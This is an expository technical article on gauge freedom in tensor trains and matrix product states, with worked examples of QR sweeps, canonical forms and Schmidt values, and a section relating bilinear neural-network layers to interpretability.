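# Gauge freedom and canonical forms of matrix product states and tensor trains

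## Tensor trains, bilinear layers and the free choice of basis between them

A tensor train writes one large array of numbers as a chain of small ones. Physicists who study quantum matter call the same object a matrix product state. Neighbouring arrays in the chain share an index. If we change the basis for that index in one array and undo the change in the other, the large array stays the same. Because of this freedom, infinitely many chains describe the same large array. A canonical form is a rule for picking one of them, or at least a small set.

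Physicists and numerical analysts use these rules to keep computations stable and to lose as little information as possible when they compress. More recently, people who study how neural networks work internally have also become interested. A bilinear layer, one kind of network layer, is exactly a small tensor, and a stack of these layers has the same free choice of basis between them. These researchers hope that a rule for choosing coordinates might give meaningful ones.

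### Tensors, contraction and the singular value decomposition

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. Most of what follows uses the example of a tensor $T_{ijk}$ whose three indices each take the values 0 and 1. Its entries are $T_{000}=2$, $T_{111}=1$ and zero for the other six.

To contract two tensors, multiply them and sum over an index they share. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case, since $(AB)_{ik}=\sum_j A_{ij}B_{jk}$ sums over the shared index $j$. Contracting the last index of $T$ with the vector $(1,1)$ gives

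$$\sum_k T_{ijk}v_k=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The indices that survive a contraction are open indices.

Any tensor can also become a matrix. Let $i$ label the rows of $T$ and let the pair $(j,k)$ label the columns, in the order 00, 01, 10, 11:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Reshaping a tensor into a matrix changes only the layout of its entries. Bridgeman and Chubb (2017) point out in *Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance* that the pairs of index values can be listed in any order, as long as they are unpacked the same way afterwards. Reshaping lets us apply every matrix tool to tensors, most importantly here the singular value decomposition.

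That decomposition writes a matrix as $M=USV^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular to each other and have length one, the same holds for $V$, and $S$ is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values, usually in decreasing order. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=4\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+2\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

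so the singular values are 4 and 2, and the singular vectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.

The Frobenius norm of a tensor is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For this matrix it is $\sqrt{9+1+1+9}=\sqrt{20}$, which equals $\sqrt{4^2+2^2}$, and in general the squared singular values add up to the squared norm. Bridgeman and Chubb single out the Eckart–Young theorem as the reason singular values matter. If we keep the $k$ largest singular values and set the rest to zero, no other matrix of rank $k$ is closer to the original in Frobenius norm. This theorem is the justification for sorting directions by singular value. In the example above, dropping the singular value 2 leaves a matrix whose entries are all 2, at distance 2 from the original, and no rank-one matrix is closer.

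### The chain formula

A tensor train with $d$ indices has one core for each index. A core is a small tensor, and it is easiest to think of it as a set of matrices, one for each value of its open index. *Optimization on the Extended Tensor-Train Manifold with Shared Factors* (2025) gives the standard formula, here with $G_k$ for the $k$-th core:

$$T_{i_1 i_2\dots i_d}=G_1(i_1)\,G_2(i_2)\cdots G_d(i_d),$$

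where $G_k(i_k)$ is a matrix of size $r_{k-1}\times r_k$ and $r_0=r_d=1$. To look up an entry, pick one matrix from each core and multiply. The first factor is a row and the last a column, so a single number comes out. The summed index between cores $k$ and $k+1$ is a bond, and its size $r_k$ is the bond dimension.

For the example tensor these cores work:

$$G_1(0)=(1\;\;0),\quad G_1(1)=(0\;\;1),\quad G_2(0)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G_2(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G_3(0)=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad G_3(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

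Entry 000 is $(1\;\;0)\,G_2(0)\,G_3(0)=2$. Entry 011 is zero because its first product, $(1\;\;0)\,G_2(1)$, is zero. In these cores, the first bond coordinate is nonzero when $i=0$, and the second is nonzero when $i=1$.

If we reshape the whole tensor into a matrix, with the first $k$ indices labelling rows and the rest labelling columns, the rank of that matrix is the smallest possible bond size $r_k$. A single train can attain all these minima at once. The reshaped example above has rank 2, so the smallest possible size of its first bond is 2.

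A tensor train can store a tensor in far fewer numbers than a full array. Eisert (2013), in *Entanglement and tensor network states*, notes that a full tensor with $d$ indices of size $n$ has $n^d$ entries, whereas a train with bonds of size $r$ needs on the order of $d\,n\,r^2$ numbers. For twenty indices of size 2, the full tensor has 1,048,576 entries, and a train whose bonds never exceed 4 stores at most 552 numbers. An arbitrary tensor may need bonds that grow exponentially with the number of indices, so the format reduces storage only when the two sides of each cut depend weakly on each other.

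Quantum physicists needed this format because the number of coefficients in a state grows exponentially with the number of particles. According to Eisert, it appeared in physics twice in one year, as the "finitely correlated states" of mathematical physics and, implicitly, in Steve White's density-matrix renormalisation group, an algorithm for finding the lowest-energy states of quantum chains. Numerical analysts arrived at it independently. In *Tensor train decomposition*, Oseledets (2011) wanted to replace an older format, a sum of products of vectors, in which even computing the number of terms needed is NP-hard.

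### Gauge freedom

Start with a single matrix that factors as $M=AB$. For any invertible $X$,

$$M=AB=(AX)(X^{-1}B).$$

Take the $2\times2$ matrix from before, with $A$ the identity and $B=M$. Then $X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-5\\1&3\end{pmatrix},$$

while $X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ gives

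$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All three factorisations are correct. The last is the singular value decomposition with its scale factors redistributed. $M$ alone does not single it out; we must also require the first factor to have perpendicular columns and the second to have perpendicular rows.

The same move works separately at each bond of a chain. If we replace $G_k(i)$ by $G_k(i)X$ and $G_{k+1}(j)$ by $X^{-1}G_{k+1}(j)$ for all $i$ and $j$, the product does not change. This is called a gauge transformation. The name comes from physics, and *Tensor Product Approximation (DMRG) and Coupled Cluster method in Quantum Chemistry* (2013) draws the comparison with gauge theories, calling the description by cores "highly redundant".

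Apply it to the first bond of the example with $X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. The first two cores become

$$G_1(0)=(1\;\;1),\quad G_1(1)=(0\;\;1),\quad G_2(0)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G_2(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every entry of $T$ is unchanged. For instance, the product for entry 011 now begins with $(1\;\;1)\,G_2(1)=(0\;\;-1+1)$, which is still zero, but now by cancellation. However, the second bond coordinate, which used to be nonzero exactly when $i=1$, is now always nonzero. The statement "coordinate 2 detects $i=1$" therefore describes the first set of cores, not the tensor.

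The columns of $AX$ span the same space as the columns of $A$, so a gauge transformation changes the axes within that space but not the space itself. It also preserves the rank across a cut and the singular values of the reshaped tensor, because these depend only on the full tensor, not on how it is split into cores. Only the axes on the internal bonds are arbitrary, so the open indices $i$, $j$ and $k$ keep their meaning.

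How much of the description is redundant? An invertible matrix on a bond of size $r_k$ has $r_k^2$ free entries. If every bond has its minimal size, two different choices of these matrices never give the same cores, so the redundancies simply add up. *High-dimensional extreme eigenvalue problems* (2026) states the resulting number of real degrees of freedom:

$$\bigl(r_0 n_1 r_1+r_1 n_2 r_2+\dots+r_{d-1}n_d r_d\bigr)-\bigl(r_1^2+r_2^2+\dots+r_{d-1}^2\bigr).$$

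The first sum counts the numbers in the cores. *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains* (2025) gives the same formula and traces the second sum to gauge invariance. Some cases worked out:

| Tensor | Entries in full | Numbers in the cores | Redundant | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 matrix, bond 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 × 2 × 2, bonds 2 and 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 indices of size 2, bonds 2, 4, …, 4, 2 | 1,048,576 | 552 | 280 | 272 |
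| 20 indices of size 10, all bonds 10 | 10²⁰ | 18,200 | 1,900 | 16,300 |

The first two rows are a sanity check. A train for a $2\times2\times2$ tensor uses sixteen numbers to represent eight entries, and the formula subtracts the eight redundant ones. In a long chain, an interior core holds $n r^2$ numbers and each bond makes $r^2$ numbers redundant, so roughly one number in $n$ is redundant. That is half of them when the indices have size 2 and a tenth when they have size 10.

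Bonds that are larger than necessary add a further redundancy. Bridgeman and Chubb note that the inserted matrix may be rectangular, provided it has an inverse on the appropriate side, and the bond then grows. Their simplest example is a state that can be described by $1\times1$ matrices or by $2\times2$ matrices padded with zeros. Trimming each bond to its minimal size removes this redundancy but leaves the square, invertible $X$ as free as before.

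### Bilinear layers

A standard layer in a neural network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry. The commonest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero. A bilinear layer has no such function. It multiplies $x$ by two matrices $L$ and $R$, multiplies the two results entry by entry (written $\odot$), and applies an output matrix $D$:

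$$y=D(Lx\odot Rx).$$

Write this out in indices and every output is a sum of products of two inputs:

$$y_o=\sum_{i,j}B_{oij}\,x_i x_j,\qquad B_{oij}=\sum_h D_{oh}L_{hi}R_{hj}.$$

So the whole layer is one tensor with three indices, one for the output and two for the same input. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, derived this form and proposed such layers as easier to study than the usual ones. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, include biases by appending a constant 1 to the input, which makes the bias terms ordinary entries of larger weight matrices.

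The tensor can show that two layers are the same when their weights look different. Take two inputs and one output. One layer has $L=R=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ and $D=(\tfrac14\;\;-\tfrac14)$, so it computes $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. Another has a single hidden unit, with $L=(1\;\;0)$, $R=(0\;\;1)$ and $D=1$. Both compute $x_1x_2$. Their tensors, with the single output index left out, are

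$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

These matrices still differ, but only because $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same number and the second layer puts all the weight on one of the two products. Averaging each matrix with its transpose removes that ambiguity and makes the two agree. The part this discards contributes nothing for any input. Pearce and colleagues use this averaging throughout.

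The same approach doesn't work for ReLU layers. Sharkey writes a ReLU layer as $m(x)\odot Wx$, where $m(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros that switches entries on and off. We can't know $m(x)$ without running the layer on $x$, so the formula doesn't explain how the layer works. In a bilinear layer the corresponding factor is $Lx$, which is linear in the input, so we can expand the product. If $x=a_1d_1+a_2d_2$ is a mixture of two input features, the entrywise product before $D$ is a sum of four terms, one for each ordered pair of features. With more features there are more pairs, but no term involves three different features. Sharkey calls this "additively pairwise" nonlinearity.

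Bilinear layers are attractive in practice because one can study them without running them on any input. Much current interpretability work collects a network's activations over a large dataset and looks for recurring directions in them. Pearce and colleagues object that this describes which features are present but not how the weights build them. Another worry is that the findings depend on the dataset. A bilinear layer's tensor can be computed from the weights alone. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, places the value of tensor theory for interpretability in this kind of weight-based description rather than in efficiency.

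Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a task from an interpretability challenge, in which contestants had to work out the rule behind a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier outputs "True" if an image resembles one secret target image or that image's negative. An earlier solution had needed the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the task, contracted the layer's tensor with the output direction "True minus False", and decomposed the resulting symmetric matrix into eigenvectors. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector computed the similarity to the target, which let them recover the rule from the weights. Their method does not work on the challenge's original architecture, so the comparison with the earlier solution is loose.

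How much this matters depends on how well bilinear layers perform. Sharkey cites experiments by Noam Shazeer in which bilinear layers matched or beat ReLU layers and did slightly worse than SwiGLU, a leading alternative, in language models of about 120 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues found equal loss for equal training time and marginally worse loss for equal data. In 2023, Sharkey considered it an open question how well bilinear layers perform at larger scale.

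### What a rule for the basis might find

In the digit example, the output direction meant "True minus False" before the decomposition, and the input coordinates could be traced back to pixels. The coordinates between two layers have no such fixed meaning. Let $h=D_1(L_1x\odot R_1x)$ be the vector that one bilinear layer passes to the next. If we replace $D_1$ with $X^{-1}D_1$, and the next layer's $L_2$ and $R_2$ with $L_2X$ and $R_2X$, for any invertible matrix $X$, every entry of $h$ can change but the network's output stays the same. A claim about the seventh coordinate of $h$ therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of $X$.

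A canonical form removes the arbitrariness by convention, typically through singular value decompositions bond by bond. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025), a blog post for interpretability researchers, recommends this because it assigns a singular value to each dimension of a bond, allows pruning, and "reveals the most compressed and natural form of a tensor network". The Eckart–Young theorem supports "compressed", at least for a single cut. "Natural" is a stronger claim, but the small tensor $T$ is an example in its favor. However badly one scrambles the first bond, decomposing the reshaped tensor returns the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, up to sign, with singular values 2 and 1, which restores the plain-words reading.

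But the example relies on perpendicular vectors. $T$ is a sum of two terms, one built from copies of $(1,0)$ and the other from copies of $(0,1)$. If we replace $(0,1)$ with $(0.6,\,0.8)$ in the second term, no singular value decomposition can return both vectors, because singular vectors are always perpendicular. Sharkey raised a related doubt in 2023, arguing that any choice of directions would be somewhat arbitrary because "linear transformations do not imply any particular privileged basis". Singular vectors of the weights are the obvious candidates, but they don't account for which inputs occur, and Sharkey suggested that statistically independent directions might work better.

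So a rule can always fix the axes of a bond, but those axes may not be features, meaning units that the later layers use. They may just be a perpendicular frame sorted by size.

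## Computing the left-, right- and mixed-canonical forms

The simplest canonical forms use an orthonormal basis for each bond, without ordering the basis vectors by singular value. One pass of QR decompositions along the chain is enough to compute them.

The QR decomposition writes a matrix as $M=QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length one) and $R$ has only zeros below its diagonal. The Gram–Schmidt procedure computes it by hand. It scales the first column of $M$ to length one, then takes each later column in turn, removes its components along the columns of $Q$ already found, and scales what is left to length one. If the columns of $M$ are linearly independent and the diagonal of $R$ must be positive, $Q$ and $R$ are unique. Not all library routines enforce the positive diagonal, so some columns of $Q$ may come out with the opposite sign.

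### The left-to-right sweep

One can build a chain from a full tensor by repeated QR decompositions, but Misguich (2026), in *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks*, points out that for large systems the full tensor is usually out of reach. The sweep therefore starts from existing cores and touches one at a time. Beginning with $k=1$:

1. Reshape core $k$ into a matrix. The left bond and the open index together label the rows, and the right bond labels the columns.
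2. Factor this matrix as $QR$.
3. Reshape $Q$ back into a core and keep it.
4. Multiply every matrix of core $k+1$ from the left by $R$.
5. Go on to core $k+1$, and stop when only the last core remains.

The full tensor stays the same because $(QR)\,G_{k+1}=Q\,(R\,G_{k+1})$. When $R$ is invertible, the step is a gauge transformation with $X=R^{-1}$.

Take the example tensor from before, now written as $T=2\,e_1\otimes e_1\otimes e_1+e_2\otimes e_2\otimes e_2$, with $e_1=(1,0)$ and $e_2=(0,1)$. (The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next.) Its natural cores have the identity matrix in first place. To hide that structure, insert $X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ on the first bond. The cores become

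$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G_2(0)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G_2(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G_3=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here the rows of $G_1$ belong to the index $i$ and its columns to the bond, while the rows of $G_3$ belong to the bond and its columns to $k$. The sweep factors the first core as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}\;\underbrace{\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{R}.$$

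We keep $Q$ as the new first core and push $R$ into the second, which gives

$$A_2(0)=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2(1)=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Stacking this core into a $4\times2$ matrix gives the columns $(1,0,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,1,0,1)/\sqrt2$. These are already orthonormal, so the second QR step leaves the core unchanged and gives $R = I$. The third core keeps its entries 2 and 1, and the sweep ends.

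All cores but the last now satisfy

$$\sum_i A_k(i)^\top A_k(i)=I,$$

which only restates that the reshaped matrix has orthonormal columns. A core with this property is isometric, and a chain built this way is left-canonical. For complex tensors, replace the transpose by the conjugate transpose here and everywhere below.

Authors differ in how they treat the last core. *Randomized algorithms for rounding in the Tensor-Train format* exempts it from the condition, whereas *The Canonical Forms of Matrix Product States in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (2025) imposes the condition on every core, which restricts the definition to tensors of norm one. Misguich factors the last core too, which leaves a single number. In the example, the last core read as a column is $(2,0,0,1)$, so that number is $\sqrt5$, the norm of $T$.

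### The mirror sweep and the orthogonality centre

To sweep from the right, group the open index with the right bond instead, so that core $k$ becomes a wide matrix, and take the QR decomposition of its transpose. *Randomized algorithms for rounding in the Tensor-Train format* (2021) spells the procedure out. The factor $Q^\top$ has orthonormal rows and becomes the new core, and $R^\top$ moves one place to the left. Every core except the first then satisfies the right-canonical condition

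$$\sum_i B_k(i)\,B_k(i)^\top=I.$$

On the scrambled cores above, the first step turns $G_3$ into the identity and pushes a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 into the second core. The next step factors the transpose of

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&0\\-2&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Orthonormalizing its rows gives $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$. We multiply the remainder $R^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}$ into the first core, which becomes $XR^\top$, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The mirror sweep has undone the scrambling, but only by coincidence, as explained at the end of this section.

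The two sweeps can also meet in the middle. Sweep from the left up to core $k-1$ and from the right down to core $k+1$, and let core $k$ absorb both remainders. Core $k$ is then the orthogonality centre, and the chain is in mixed-canonical form. *Low-Rank Tensor Networks for Dimensionality Reduction and Large-Scale Optimization Problems* (2016) gives pseudocode for this under the name "n-orthogonalization". A left-canonical chain is the case with the centre at the far right. With the centre at core 2, the example reads

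$$A_1=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C(0)=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&0\\-\sqrt2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad C(1)=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The centre can also be a matrix on a bond, between a left-canonical part and a right-canonical part. Vancraeynest-De Cuiper, Wiesiolek and Verstraete (2025), in *Les Houches Lecture Notes on Tensor Networks*, allow any matrix there. *The Canonical Forms of Matrix Product States in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* reserves the name "mixed-canonical" for chains in which this matrix is diagonal with non-negative entries, which QR sweeps alone don't achieve in general. Below, "mixed-canonical" allows any matrix on the bond.

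### Why the centre carries the norm

First, the whole left part is orthonormal if its cores are. Let $L_k$ be the matrix obtained by multiplying out the first $k$ cores, with the open indices labelling rows and bond $k$ labelling columns. Each block of rows of $L_k$ is $L_{k-1}A_k(i)$ for one value of $i$, so

$$L_k^\top L_k=\sum_i A_k(i)^\top\,L_{k-1}^\top L_{k-1}\,A_k(i)=\sum_i A_k(i)^\top A_k(i)=I.$$

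The middle step assumes by induction that $L_{k-1}$ has orthonormal columns, starting from $L_0=1$. Similarly, the part to the right of the centre is a matrix $R$ with orthonormal rows (this $R$ is not the earlier triangular factor).

Now fix the centre's own index at $i$. The corresponding slice of $T$, written as a matrix, is $L\,C(i)\,R$, and its squared norm is

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(R^\top C(i)^\top L^\top L\,C(i)\,R\bigr)=\operatorname{tr}\bigl(C(i)^\top C(i)\,RR^\top\bigr)=\|C(i)\|^2.$$

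Summing over $i$ gives $\|T\|^2=\|C\|^2$. In the example, $C(0)$ contributes $2+2$ and $C(1)$ contributes $\tfrac12+\tfrac12$, for a total of 5.

*Very Large-Scale Singular Value Decomposition Using Tensor Train Networks* (2014) expresses the same fact by fixing all cores but one and writing $T$ as a linear function of the remaining core, $T=Fc$, where $c$ lists that core's entries. The matrix $F$ has orthonormal columns when the other cores are properly orthogonalised.

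The proof also shows that the centre alone holds the norm of every slice along its own index. For example, the centre gives $4/5$ as the share of the squared norm of $T$ that belongs to $j=0$. This is correct, since the only entries of $T$ are 2 and 1. The scrambled core $G_2$ that we started from would give $2/3$. A code example by Misguich shows the same problem. It adds six copies of state 0 with weight 0.25 to six copies of state 1 with weight 0.75, then computes the average of an operator at the third position that is $+1$ on state 0 and $-1$ on state 1. The correct value is $-0.8$, but reading it off the third core gives a wrong answer until the program moves the centre there.

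### Cost, and when to use which form

For index size $n$ and bond size $r$, each step factors an $nr\times r$ matrix and multiplies the triangular factor into the next core. Both take on the order of $nr^3$ operations. *Parallel Algorithms for Tensor Train Arithmetic* (2020) gives a leading term of $3\,d\,n\,r^3$ for a chain of $d$ cores, divided by the number of processors. This count is for orthonormal factors kept in implicit form, and writing them out takes more operations. For the earlier chain of twenty indices of size 10, with all bonds of size 10, the leading term is 600,000 operations. Doubling the bond size multiplies the leading term by eight.

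The sweep is worthwhile when it makes later steps faster or more accurate. Contracting a general chain with itself also takes on the order of $d\,n\,r^3$ operations, according to *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* (2010), whereas computing the average of an operator at a single position takes $n^2r^2$ once the centre is there. Physicists therefore measure such quantities position by position as they move the centre along the chain, with a single QR step for each move. One sweep in each direction is enough to obtain the centre core for every position. *Tucker Tensor Train Taylor Series* (2026) first makes the chain right-canonical, then sweeps back from the left and records each core just before orthogonalising it, when everything to its left is left-canonical and everything to its right is still right-canonical.

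Compression from left to right usually starts from a right-canonical chain, and compression from right to left starts from a left-canonical one. *Randomized algorithms for rounding in the Tensor-Train format* orders the steps this way. Without the first sweep, which brings the chain into canonical form, the part beyond the cut would stretch some directions and shrink others, so a small singular value at the bond could still correspond to a large part of $T$.

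The mixed form suits algorithms that improve one core at a time. If we want $T=Fc$ to approximate a target $y$ and $F$ has orthonormal columns, the best core is $c=F^\top y$, with no system of equations to solve. *Fundamental Tensor Operations for Large-Scale Data Analysis in Tensor Train Formats* (2014) credits orthogonal cores with better convergence and less computation. *Equivariant Tensor Network Potentials* (2023) orthogonalises during training to keep the weights from growing needlessly. Gauge freedom allows this growth because one core can grow by a factor of a thousand while its neighbour shrinks by the same factor, leaving $T$ unchanged.

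QR is faster than a singular value decomposition, but it doesn't give the singular values or, in its ordinary form, the rank across a cut. It shrinks a bond that is larger than the number of rows in the reshaped core, so a first bond of size 5 on an index of size 2 drops to size 2. It may still leave other superfluous directions in place. If the first core were $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, ordinary QR would return two basis vectors, and only a row of zeros in $R$ would show that the second contributes nothing to $T$.

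### Checking that a sweep worked

Two things can go wrong independently, so each needs its own test. The first test is whether the cores are isometric. It involves computing $\sum_i A_k(i)^\top A_k(i)-I$ for each core to the left of the centre and $\sum_i A_k(i) A_k(i)^\top-I$ for each core to the right. In double precision, the entries of these matrices should be around $10^{-14}$ or smaller for bonds of modest size.

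A program that does not multiply $R$ into the next core would still produce isometries and pass this test, but the resulting tensor would be wrong. The second test therefore compares the tensor before and after the conversion. For a small example, one can multiply out all the cores and compare every entry. For a long chain, comparing a few hundred randomly chosen entries is quick, but it can miss errors if the tensor is mostly zeros.

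A more thorough check computes the distance between the old chain $T$ and the new chain $T'$. The formula $\|T\|^2-2\langle T,T'\rangle+\|T'\|^2$ for the squared distance subtracts nearly equal numbers and can't resolve relative errors much below $10^{-8}$. It is better to build the difference $T-T'$ as a chain and compute its norm. Misguich constructs the sum of two chains by placing their matrices in diagonal blocks, so the bond sizes add. Flipping the sign of one core of $T'$ beforehand gives the difference instead. After a sweep, the norm of the difference chain equals the norm of its centre core. The sweep uses the code under test, so it is worth running the isometry test on the difference chain as well.

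### The freedom that remains

The sweep above returned the vectors $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(-e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ as the basis of the first bond. $T$ does not determine this choice of basis. We built $T$ from $e_1$ and $e_2$, each of which now has two bond coordinates of equal magnitude. The chain passes all checks and is a correct left-canonical form of $T$.

The isometry condition narrows the gauge freedom without ending it. Suppose $A$ and $AX$ both have orthonormal columns. Then

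$$I=(AX)^\top(AX)=X^\top A^\top A\,X=X^\top X,$$

so $X$ must be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or a reflection. Conversely, every orthogonal $X$ preserves the condition, and so does its inverse when the next core absorbs it. The same argument applies to each bond in turn. For complex tensors the remaining matrices are unitary, as Vancraeynest-De Cuiper and colleagues note. An orthogonal matrix on a bond of size $r$ has $r(r-1)/2$ free numbers, against $r^2$ for an invertible one. For the earlier chain of twenty indices of size 2, with bonds of size 2 and 4, the redundancy falls from 280 numbers to 104. On a bond of size 2, a single angle remains, plus a possible reflection.

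The old cores decide which angle comes out. All the rows in this table start from chains for the same $T$:

| First core | Procedure | Basis on the first bond |
|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | left-to-right sweep | $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2,\;(-e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ |
| $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | left-to-right sweep | $e_2,\;e_1$ |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | right-to-left sweep, then left-to-right | $e_1,\;e_2$ |
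| rotation by 30° | left-to-right sweep | $(0.87,\,0.50),\;(-0.50,\,0.87)$ |

The second row is the hardest to reconcile with reading meaning into the coordinates. Its first core is the first row's core with the two columns swapped, so the rows differ only in which value of the bond we list first. Gram–Schmidt starts from the first column, which here is $e_2$. The last row shows that any orthonormal basis can come out, because QR returns the first core unchanged if it is already a rotation.

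A QR sweep therefore doesn't erase the old gauge. The first basis vector on the first bond is the first column of the old core, scaled to length one. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026) describes using gauge freedom to randomise a model's cores without changing its predictions, which makes it harder to extract information about the training data from the parameters. A QR sweep is deterministic, so it can't replace that randomisation.

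In the left-canonical form, the bond axes stand for orthonormal vectors, so the lengths of vectors on the bond and the angles between them equal those of the corresponding vectors on the left-hand indices. This was not true in the scrambled chain, where the two bond axes stood for $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, which have different lengths and meet at 45°. After the sweep, we can measure distances and compare subspaces on the bond without the choice of rotation affecting the result, although the individual axes are still arbitrary.

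The example also shows why the sizes of the coordinates are no help at this stage. Split $T$ at the first bond and pair each left basis vector with what multiplies it on the right. The partners are $(2,0,0,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-2,0,0,1)/\sqrt2$. They are equally long, so the two coordinates look equally important, although one term of $T$ is twice the size of the other. Nor are the partners perpendicular: their inner product is $-\tfrac32$. *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* warns that a left-canonical chain looks "tantalizingly close" to a singular value decomposition across the cut but isn't one, because only the left half is orthonormal. If we make the right half orthonormal too, the first bond carries the matrix

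$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and a singular value decomposition of this small matrix removes the leftover rotation, provided its singular values differ.

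## Computing the Vidal form and checking what it leaves undetermined

In the example the singular values do differ. Call the matrix on the first bond $M$. Its decomposition $M=USV^\top$ is

$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $U$ into the first core $A_1$ gives the identity matrix, so the bond's basis vectors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, with sizes 2 and 1. All the scrambled chains for $T$ in the last section lead to these same two vectors, up to sign.

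### The Schmidt decomposition at one cut

Reshape $T$ into a matrix at bond $k$, as before, and write its singular value decomposition as a sum:

$$T=\sum_{a=1}^{r}s_a\;l_a\otimes r_a,\qquad s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_r>0,$$

where the $l_a$ are orthonormal and so are the $r_a$. Physicists call this the Schmidt decomposition. The $s_a$ are the Schmidt values of the cut, and $l_a$ and $r_a$ are its left and right Schmidt vectors. The number of terms $r$, which is the minimal bond size from before, is the Schmidt rank.

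For a long chain, the matrix $T$ is too large to write down, but we can find its Schmidt values from the small matrix on the bond. In mixed-canonical form $T=LMR$, where $L$ has orthonormal columns, $R$ has orthonormal rows and $M$ is the $r\times r$ matrix on the bond. If $M=USV^\top$ is an SVD, then $LU$ has orthonormal columns and $V^\top R$ has orthonormal rows, so $T=(LU)S(V^\top R)$ is an SVD of $T$. The diagonal of $S$ therefore holds the Schmidt values of the whole tensor across that bond, and we only need to decompose $M$ to compute them.

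A second route goes through the Gram matrix of the bond, $MM^\top$. Its eigenvectors are the columns of $U$ and its eigenvalues are the squared Schmidt values. In the example,

$$MM^\top=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}5&-3\\-3&5\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 4 and 1. For a quantum state of norm one, this is the reduced density matrix of the left part, and its eigenvalues are probabilities. The two routes agree in exact arithmetic, but squaring loses precision. If the largest Schmidt value is 1, a Schmidt value of $10^{-9}$ becomes an eigenvalue of $10^{-18}$, which is below the rounding error of double precision.

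### Every cut at once

A mixed-canonical chain displays the Schmidt values of one bond. In 2003, Vidal, in *Efficient classical simulation of slightly entangled quantum computations*, introduced a form that displays all of them:

$$T_{i_1\dots i_d}=\Gamma_1(i_1)\,\lambda_1\,\Gamma_2(i_2)\,\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_{d-1}\,\Gamma_d(i_d).$$

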